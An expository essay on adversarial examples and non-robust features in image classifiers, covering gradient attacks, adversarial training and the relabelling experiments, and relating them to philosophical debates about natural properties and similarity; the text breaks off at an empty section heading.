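# Adversarial examples and non-robust features as evidence that neural networks judge similarity differently from people

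## Adversarial examples and the idea of a natural property

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it while people still see the original category. In the best-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers first described such images in 2013 and soon found them for many kinds of networks.

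Much of the early work treated adversarial examples as a security problem, since people may try to deceive a car's camera or a malware filter. Adversarial examples also bear on an old question about similarity. Any two things are alike in endlessly many respects, so whoever sorts things into kinds must rely on some respects and ignore the rest. When a person sees two images as the same and a network puts them in different categories, the network may be relying on respects that people ignore. Its similarity structure, meaning which inputs it treats as alike and how alike, would then differ from the human one. Or the network may rely on roughly the same respects as people and make mistakes. Which explanation is right also matters to philosophers, because some hold that certain ways of sorting things are natural as a fact about the world, regardless of who does the sorting.

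### How a classifier learns and how an attacker misleads it

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. An image classifier is a function that takes this list, x, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. It labels the image with the category that has the highest probability. A neural network classifier computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps among them. The result depends on the network's weights, often millions of numbers, written together as θ.

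Training sets the network's weights θ using images x that each come with a correct label y. The loss function L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives y a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with other images, many thousands of times. This procedure trains the network to predict correct labels but does not specify which properties of the images it should use to do so.

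Much of the evidence comes from a few collections of labelled images. MNIST consists of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is far larger and more varied, and its usual version has 1,000 categories. A network that takes ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 numbers per image.

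An attacker uses the same calculus but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss, and the attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss. To keep the change invisible, the attacker stays within a perturbation budget ε, which often limits how far any single value may move. With ε = 8/255, no value may move by more than eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

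Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect and coined the term. They were examining an assumption implicit in much of the field's thinking, that a network which classifies an image correctly will do the same for the image's near-identical neighbours. So they looked for the smallest change r that would push an image x into a category l of their choosing:

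minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r in the permitted range

Here f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they used an approximate search. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for digit classifiers, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a network trained on about ten million images from YouTube. They also took random ImageNet photographs and altered them until AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion across 64 such examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

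The result was odd because the networks were not fragile in general. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size.

### Why many tiny changes add up

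Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are rare but spread densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation that uses only a dot product.

Take a classifier that computes a single score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, w·x. Add a perturbation η to the image and the score becomes

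w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The attacker increases the score most by adding ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each pixel with a negative weight, which can be written η = ε sign(w). Each of these changes raises the score, so if the image has n values and the weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. This increase grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

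As an invented but reasonable example, let m be 0.01 and ε be 0.007. The score then moves by about 0.2 for a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, and by about 10.5 for the ImageNet photograph, with n = 150,528. If the photograph starts with a score of 5, which the usual logistic formula converts to a 99.3% probability of "panda", the attack can lower the score to −5.5 and the probability to 0.4%. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.007, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.03 for the photograph, which is nearly 400 times smaller than the attacker's. So a network can tolerate heavy noise and still fail on a perturbation that nobody can see.

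A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its designers keep it close to linear because that makes it easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat it as linear near a given image and put the gradient in the place of w:

η = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

They named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the earlier search was slow and computationally demanding. In the panda demonstration, they applied it to the ImageNet network GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A later review of attacks, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes the demonstration's three panels as the clean photograph, the perturbation, and the sum of the two, which the network classified as a gibbon.

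The best evidence for the linear account is that simple linear models have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is little more than the dot product above, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25, which people can still read easily. Folds in a complicated decision boundary can't explain these errors, because a linear model's boundary is flat. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed digits at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied ε along a single direction and found that the misclassified images formed long unbroken stretches, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

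The linearity account explains how a small change can have a large effect given the weights, but not what the weights respond to. They might respond to a real pattern that people overlook or to an accident of training, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledged that linearity does not explain all the errors they saw. Theorists are still studying the causes, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the question for convolutional networks, which long dominated image recognition.

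### Transfer between networks

A perturbation built to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different design and different training images. If each perturbation fooled only the network it was built against, adversarial examples would be of limited interest to anyone studying similarity.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and a third network on the second half, then altered the test digits to fool one of the first two networks. With the smallest perturbations that fooled that network, the other network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of the altered digits, and the network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of similar size produced error rates of 2% to 3%. When they enlarged the perturbations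 by more than half without changing their directions, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still produced an error rate below 3%. How often adversarial examples transfer therefore depends heavily on the size of the perturbation.

Different networks also tend to give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested a plain linear classifier on them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing among the nine wrong digits. Their explanation is that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that best fits it, and so have similar weights. A third model of a very different type, which responds only to inputs close to stored templates, gave the same digit as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where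 both were wrong.

Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, they are hard to dismiss as a quirk of one training run. The common cause could be patterns in the images that every network picks up, or a property the networks share, such as near-linearity. Transfer alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Adversarial training

The most direct remedy is to train on the perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea the form that most later experiments use. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average of the worst-case loss small:

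min over θ of E( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

E is the average over images and their labels, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that does the most damage to a fixed network. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage. At each step, the trainer finds new perturbations against the current network and then updates the weights using them.

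For the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small fast-gradient-sign steps, and after each step it moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the edge. Restarting from many random points led to nearly the same loss each time, which they took as evidence that the method comes close to the worst case an attacker with gradients can find. Their best CIFAR-10 network in 2017 still classified 46% of images correctly under this attack, and their best MNIST network more than 89%. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that random noise could not replace adversarial examples in training. Training on noisy digits left error rates under attack at 86% or higher, while training on adversarial digits lowered the rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

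The part of the formula that matters for similarity is S. Mądry and colleagues wrote that they chose it to capture perceptual similarity between images, and they used the simplest candidate, a limit on how much each pixel's value may change. Adversarial training thus builds one fact about human vision into the network, that people do not notice very small changes. The limit is a crude stand-in for the rest of perceptual similarity. A photograph shifted sideways by two pixels looks the same to people, yet many of its pixel values change by far more than the usual limit. Mądry and colleagues left better notions of perceptual similarity to future work. Only measurement can show whether a network that has learned this one fact also comes closer to human perception in other ways.

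### Similarity needs a selection among properties

"Captures perceptual similarity" sounds like a modest engineering requirement. Philosophers have found similarity much harder to pin down, and the difficulty starts with counting.

If any collection of things, however arbitrary, counts as a property that its members share, then two nearly identical images share no more properties than two very different ones. Consider two nearly identical photographs of a panda, one of a gibbon and one of a truck. There are 16 possible collections of these four images. Exactly four contain both pandas, but four also contain the first panda and the truck, and the same is true of any other pair. With more images the numbers grow, but they stay equal for every pair. Lewis (1983) makes the general point in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share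 infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly unlike. Judgements of similarity are therefore only possible if some properties count and most do not.

The word "feature" in machine learning has the same problem. A feature is any function from an input to a number that a classifier could use, whether or not a person could name it. There are too many features to list, and two images with the same value for one will have different values for another.

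Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that prediction has the same problem, using an invented word, "grue". In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, the definition depends on a chosen time t. Things that someone observes before t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. If t is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not observed before t is blue. People confidently predict that those emeralds are green. "Green" is projectible, meaning that its observed instances support predictions about new ones, and "grue" is not.

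Goodman argued that we cannot disqualify "grue" for having a definition that mentions a time. His argument uses "bleen", the counterpart of "grue" with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman concluded that the only reason to prefer "green" is its long use in past predictions. W. V. Quine later looked to evolution for a better reason.

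Training a neural network raises a similar problem. Countless functions give the right label for every training image but disagree elsewhere, and training selects one of them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argued for this connection between adversarial examples and Goodman's riddle in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. The parallel is imperfect because "green" and "grue" apply differently only to things that nobody has yet observed, whereas a network and a person can disagree about an image that differs from a familiar one by a step or two in each pixel's value.

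Lewis responded that properties are unequal in themselves. A small minority are natural properties, the ones "whose sharing makes for resemblance" and on which the causal powers of things depend. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being green is more natural than being grue, but far less natural than having electric charge, which is one of the perfectly natural properties that Lewis expected physics to discover. No property in an image dataset is close to perfectly natural, including being a panda. For pandas and gibbons, the relevant comparison is between a fairly natural property and its arbitrary rivals.

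Lewis insisted that people do not make a property natural by taking an interest in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this view, some properties would be more natural than others even if intelligent life had never existed. The encyclopedia also reports that some philosophers think the whole distinction projects human concerns onto the world, and that apart from those concerns nothing of theoretical interest separates green from grue.

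Lewis also used natural properties to help explain what fixes the meanings of words. Hilary Putnam had argued that if the only constraint on interpreting a language is that its speakers' best theory should come out true, then almost any interpretation will do, provided that the world contains enough things. Lewis replied that some candidate meanings are more eligible than others, and that eligibility depends on naturalness. An interpretation on which a word means grue is to that extent worse than one on which it means blue. Reference magnetism is the current name for the view that, other things equal, words refer to the more natural of the candidate properties that fit their use. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* traces the view's place in Lewis's thought to the 1980s. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne have defended a weaker view, on which natural properties are easier to refer to. The Stanford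 Encyclopedia illustrates this with intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, who would be much more likely to have a word for triangles than one for some gerrymandered class of three-to-five-sided figures.

An image classifier sorts things without human eyes or human ancestors, though it is very different from an alien with a language.

### From a flipped label to a different similarity structure

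An early version of the inference appears in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University. The argument, labelled as speculation, is that people cannot tell an adversarial example from the original and networks can, so the human perceptual feature space must be "very different from the network's". Goodfellow and colleagues drew a related conclusion. Computer-vision researchers had been using the distance between a network's internal features to measure how different two images look, and that measure is plainly flawed if an imperceptible change can move an image into another class.

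Both move quickly. Spelled out, the argument needs several premises:

1. For most images that an ordinarily trained network classifies correctly, some change within a small budget flips the label, although people see the same category as before. (Experiments can test this.)
2. The label flips because the change alters features that the network also relies on to classify unaltered images, and that do predict the category there. (Experiments can test this.)
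3. People do not rely on those features. (Experiments can test this, with human subjects.)
4. The features that a perceiver or network relies on determine which inputs it treats as alike. (This is partly a matter of definition, though experiments can measure how far two similarity structures differ.)
5. Therefore the network's similarity structure differs from the human one.
6. Natural properties are those whose sharing makes for real resemblance, whoever is judging. (No experiment can test this.)
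7. Therefore, where the two structures differ, at least one of them fails to follow the natural properties.

Someone who rejects premise 6 can accept everything down to line 5 and conclude that resemblance is relative to a kind of perceiver.

The first premise is the most secure, although for its claim about people the early papers relied on the researchers' own judgment of the images. The fourth is weaker than it looks. A network may place a panda photograph and its perturbed copy far apart and still rank pandas in general as more like gibbons than like trucks, as people do. Networks and people can differ on images that are nearly identical and still broadly agree on images that are further apart, so line 5 could be true even if the difference is quite small.

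The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and another of Lewis's examples shows why. Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person doing sums is adding and not "quadding", where quadding gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for anything beyond some bound. Every sum the person has done so far may fit both. Lewis answered that addition is the default interpretation because it is more natural than quadding, and that only positive evidence for quadding could overturn it. A person who gets a long sum wrong is normally adding badly rather than following a strange rule correctly.

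The gibbon label can be read in the same two ways. The network may be tracking pandas and making an error, or it may be tracking something else that coincides with pandas in ordinary photographs. Lewis was writing about thinkers with beliefs and intentions, and it is debatable whether the presumption applies to a classifier. Even so, a flipped label is poor evidence for the second reading, because a network that was tracking pandas and made a mistake would produce it too. Better evidence would be that a new network can learn to recognise real, unaltered pandas from the features that caused the flip.

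## A network that learns from images that look mislabelled to people

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues added small perturbations to ordinary photographs to make a trained network misclassify them. They then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the resulting collection looks like dogs marked "frog" and cats marked "deer". A new network trained only on these images classified many ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations had altered features that really predict the category, and that networks use such features because ordinary training rewards the use of anything predictive.

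### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions cover the simplest case, with two categories and a label y that is either +1 or −1. They rescale every feature f so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a positive average E means that the feature tends to indicate the right category. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ in the permitted set Δ(x):

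E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make its correlation with the label negative.

Suppose the categories are cat (+1) and ship (−1), and a measure of furriness has an average product of 0.6 with the label. If an attacker can lower that average by at most 0.1, furriness is 0.5-robustly useful. Suppose a faint pattern in the pixels also has an average product of 0.6 with the label, but the attacker can lower it by 1.5. Its average under attack is then −0.9, so a classifier under attack would do better to ignore the pattern.

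In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total is its answer. Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends only on how well the total agrees with the label. Furriness and the pixel pattern improve that agreement equally well, so both receive weight. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, so putting weight on the pixel pattern raises the loss.

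The line between robust and non-robust features depends on Δ, which people choose. If Δ allowed large enough changes, an attacker could reverse furriness too. The paper's lead author, posting on Reddit as andrew_ilyas, wrote that without people in the loop, a classifier has no good reason to distinguish the two kinds of feature, and that people are the ones who decide small distances between pixel values matter.

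### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, in which they merged some of the original classes into nine broad animal categories. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a standard network on the ordinary training images. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional design.
2. For each training image x with label y, choose a target category t.
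3. Run projected gradient descent against the trained network for 100 steps, to find a perturbation within the budget that makes the network classify the image as t.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t and discard y.
5. Train a new network from scratch, in the ordinary way, on the stored pairs alone.
6. Test the new network on untouched test images with their correct labels.

The budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the ImageNet images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value by a little over 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

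They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, t is equally likely to be any category. In the permuted version, t is always the category after the original one in a fixed list, so every cat is labelled "deer" and every dog is labelled "frog".

| Training set for the new network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
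| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are all the same size. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes behind the nine categories are dog breeds, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%. The new networks can't have learned to do this from label frequency, since random targets are spread evenly and permuted targets give every dog some other label. But a network that recognised dogs and little else could still do well on this test, so the CIFAR-10 figures are better evidence.

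*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why a meaningless weakness in the first network could not account for these results. If that network had, through some accident of training, put a large weight on a pixel pattern unrelated to the categories, an attacker could have added the pattern to push an image towards one category and subtracted it to push the image towards another. A new network trained on those images would have learned to connect the pattern with the labels, and would then have failed on real photographs, where the pattern carries no information. The actual networks scored far above chance, so many of the perturbations must have contained features that also predict the category in unaltered photographs.

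The networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with permuted ones on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so the result probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the original test images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target version to five sets of medical images, and *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that very simple networks can learn this way.

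### Why permuted targets are the harder test

In the random version, a network might still learn from visible features. The visible animal has no connection with the new label before the perturbation, but the perturbation may shift visible features very slightly toward the target. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.1.

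With random targets, half the cats keep the label "cat", and the attack raises their feature to 1.1. The other half are relabelled "dog", and the attack lowers their feature to 0.9. Dogs that keep their label end up at −1.1, and dogs relabelled "cat" at −0.9. If "cat" counts as +1 and "dog" as −1, the average product of the feature and the new label rises from 0 before the attack to 0.1 after it. This correlation is weak but positive, so a network that learned it would classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly without using any non-robust feature.

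With permuted targets, every cat has the label "dog" and a feature of 0.9, and every dog has the label "cat" and a feature of −0.9. The average product of label and feature is −0.9. A network that learns from this feature will misclassify ordinary cats and dogs.

A network can fit the labels in the permuted training set in two ways. It can recognise the visible animal and answer with the next category in the list, or it can respond to the features that the perturbation added. Only the second rule gives correct answers on untouched photographs. Ilyas and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network gave the correct category for 43.7% of test images and the next category in the list for 16.2%, so the features from the perturbations influenced it more than the animals that people see.

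A control experiment strengthens the comparison. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the permuted set using a robust network in steps 1 and 3. Perturbations of this size seldom change a robust network's output, so they add little that predicts the target. The network trained on this new set assigned 5.8% of test images to the correct category and 65.5% to the next one in the list. Evidently, a network can learn the visible rule when the training images contain no strong alternative.

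The same control with random targets gave 25.2%, which is poor but well above chance. Visible features that the attack had slightly strengthened could explain this and may have contributed to the 63.3% as well, but they can't explain the permuted result.

The permuted set also addresses a gap in the definitions. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could count as useful and non-robust only because it mixes a reliable measure, such as furriness, with a fragile quantity that predicts nothing. An attacker could reverse the mixture by changing only the fragile part. If all non-robust features were like that, the permuted set would have paired their reliable parts with the wrong labels, and the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs.

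These results don't imply that every adversarial example works through useful features. Ilyas and colleagues say that other causes may exist. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful.

### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features make standard networks vulnerable, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a fairly robust network. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to filter out the non-robust ones.

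They took the activations in the network's next-to-last layer as the features it uses, and wrote g(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces. For each training image x, they picked another training image x₀ at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent, usually for 1,000 steps, to make its activations match those of x:

minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂, starting from xᵣ = x₀

Ilyas and colleagues gave the finished image xᵣ the label of x. It resembles x in the features that the robust network uses, and should still resemble x₀ in all others. Because x₀ was chosen without regard to the label, those other features should not help predict the label. This assumes that the matching process does not change the other features, which Ilyas and colleagues could not check directly.

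They then trained a network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter. The resulting images look more like x₀ than like x, so they appear mislabelled to people. The accuracies below are for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, without an attack and under attacks of two sizes.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
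|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to a robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to a standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on robustified images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, although the training set contained no adversarial examples. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered that accuracy by at most two percentage points. The result held when the new network had a different design from the network used to filter the images, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

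Training on robustified images used the same network design and gradient descent as before, so it is hard to attribute adversarial examples entirely to those two. The results don't show that the data is the only cause either. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some architectures might be unable to learn the useful non-robust features in a dataset.

The new network is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Part of the gap arises because robustified images differ from ordinary ones. Under the smaller attack, a network scored 48.3% on ordinary test images and 62.5% on robustified ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason, which is that some non-robust features survive the filtering.

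### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case that can be solved exactly. The points in two categories follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier assigns a point x to a category by the sign of x·(Σ⁻¹μ). When the coordinates vary independently, each coordinate's weight is its value in μ divided by its variance.

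An invented example has two coordinates. The first has a mean of 1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first coordinate alone identifies the category correctly 84.1% of the time. The second alone is right 97.7% of the time, because its means are five times closer together but its standard deviation is ten times smaller. The best classifier using both gives them weights of 1 and 20 and is right 98.7% of the time.

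Suppose an attacker can move each point by a distance of 0.4. Moving a typical point along the first coordinate takes it from 1 to 0.6, which is still well on the correct side. Moving it along the second takes it from 0.2 to −0.2, the centre of the other category. The attacker's best move is almost entirely along the second coordinate, which is a useful non-robust feature, and this lowers the classifier's accuracy to 8.9%.

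The two moves are equally long on the attacker's ruler. Measured in standard deviations, which is how the classifier in effect measures them, one has a length of 0.4 and the other a length of 4. Ilyas and colleagues prove that vulnerability in this model comes from the mismatch between the two rulers. If the attacker pays a price C for the size of a perturbation in place of a fixed limit, the extra loss from the attack is

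tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

where d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For a given total variance, this is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, so that the two rulers agree apart from scale. With C = 200, the formula gives 3.01 for the example, and 0.04 if the same total variance is split evenly between the coordinates.

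Adversarial training in this model leaves the centres where they are and changes the spread that the classifier assumes, from Σ to

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. (The theorem lets the budget hold on average rather than for every point.) For a budget of 0.4, the assumed variances in the example rise from 1 to 1.33 and from 0.01 to 0.22. The narrow coordinate now counts as about 22 times more variable than it is, and the weights become 0.75 and 0.90. Accuracy without an attack drops from 98.7% to 89.1%, and accuracy under attack rises from 8.9% to 72.9%.

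Adversarial training also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the two centres. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 76° to 39°. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result and suggest that it explains why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

In this model, adversarial training blends the data's way of measuring distance with the attacker's. The attacker measures plain distance between pixel values, so the model predicts that a robust network's similarity structure moves towards pixel distance, and towards human perception only as far as pixel distance agrees with human perception.

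Results for Gaussian data can fail for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives an example close to the relabelling experiment. In a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy after training on data that a strong attacker has left almost entirely mislabelled, but this does not carry over to the photographs in CIFAR-10. Although the Gaussian model explains how a highly predictive feature can also be fragile, the evidence that photographs contain such features has to come from the experiments.

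### Shared features and transfer

Useful non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If these features are part of the data, two networks trained on separate samples of the same data are likely to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those features will then fool both networks. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which networks all resemble the best linear classifier for the task, but it adds a reason why the networks' weights should agree.

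Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five network architectures. They trained each one on the permuted set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images, which indicates how readily it learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each architecture on ordinary images and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. Architectures that had learned more from the permuted set were also easier to fool. VGG, an older design, had the lowest accuracy and was fooled least often. The pattern was the same when they counted only cases where the fooled network gave the attacker's intended category.

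Five architectures are a small sample, but another result supports the same conclusion. Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. According to Engstrom and colleagues, this result falls on the trend line for the five architectures.

Earlier, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had also connected transfer to what networks learn. Perturbations transferred between two models of handwritten digits more than 60% of the time. After the researchers altered the digits so that the models would learn different features, each model was still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. An attacker had to combine both perturbations to fool both models.

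If networks share features, they should also tend to make the same mistakes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this on three image datasets in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. When a perturbation fooled a second network, that network usually gave the same wrong category as the first. Across pairs of networks, the fraction of images that fooled the second network correlated above 0.99 with the fraction that produced the same mistake. This correlation is partly arithmetic, since the first fraction consists mostly of the second.

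However, even very similar networks made some different mistakes. In one setting, two networks with the same architecture and starting weights gave different wrong answers for around 20% of the images. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can add features of two categories at once. If a cat photograph gains features of both dogs and frogs, one network may give more weight to the dog features and another to the frog features. The researchers found evidence that such images contain features of both wrong categories. With this addition, the theory fits more of the data but is harder to refute, because it now allows networks to make either the same mistake or different ones.

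*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that perturbations transfer much better when the attacker builds them against a slightly robust network instead of a standard one. The features that networks share most may therefore be moderately fragile, not the most fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks with different training objectives, such as predicting labels and filling in hidden parts of an image. Networks trained on the same dataset may therefore not learn the same features if their objectives differ.

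### Tails and ears

Ilyas and colleagues remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. This is because the loss does not favour features that people can name. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people expect a classifier to use the features they would use.

"Natural to a classifier" is a weaker notion than Lewis's naturalness, which does not depend on who is sorting. A follower of Lewis could accept everything Ilyas and colleagues say about the loss and still hold that having a tail is a fairly natural property, that a faint pixel pattern is a very unnatural one, and that ordinary training is therefore a poor guide to natural properties. The experiments don't settle whether this view is right.

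The remark also does not imply that networks treat all predictive features alike. In the permuted set, the visible animals and the added features both predicted the labels, but the new network's predictions followed the added features much more often. The loss may not favour any feature, but architecture and gradient descent evidently make some easier to learn than others. When a Reddit commenter suggested that robust features contribute most to accuracy, andrew_ilyas replied that the experiments do not show whether robust or non-robust features are more important in general.

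"Equally predictive" also has a narrow meaning here. People chose CIFAR-10's ten categories and labelled the images, and a non-robust feature counts as useful only because it agrees with those labels. The network has learned to sort images into human categories using evidence that people don't use, which is a smaller departure from human judgement than having its own categories. The predictions also concern photographs from much the same source. Ilyas said on Reddit that the theory doesn't cover transfer from one dataset to another. A pattern that marks frogs in CIFAR-10 might mark them in any photograph, or only in photographs collected and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in the same way.

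## Whether the hidden patterns belong to the data or to the network

The online journal Distill ran six comments on the relabelling experiment, with replies from Ilyas and colleagues, three months after they published it. A network that learns to recognise frogs from perturbed photographs of dogs could be learning a pattern that real frogs have in common, or a peculiarity of the network that produced the perturbations.

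Nobody disputes the basic result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports no failed replications. Distill's editors had expected trouble replicating the result, because researchers in this field have to act as both attacker and defender and can easily use too weak an attack. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the experiment independently.

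But the size of the effect varies widely. With permuted targets, where the visible animal always points to a wrong answer, Ilyas and colleagues reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Crawford and colleagues reached 33.4%, Nakkiran 33.2% or 23.7% depending on how he limited the perturbation, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*.

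In Nakkiran's 23.7% run, the new network gave the next category in the list for 40.4% of test images, so it relied more on the visible animals than on the added features. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite, and Engstrom and colleagues replied to him by citing their own finding. Networks can evidently learn from the added features in all these set-ups, but whether they rely on them more than on the visible content depends on the details.

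### Faint traces of visible features

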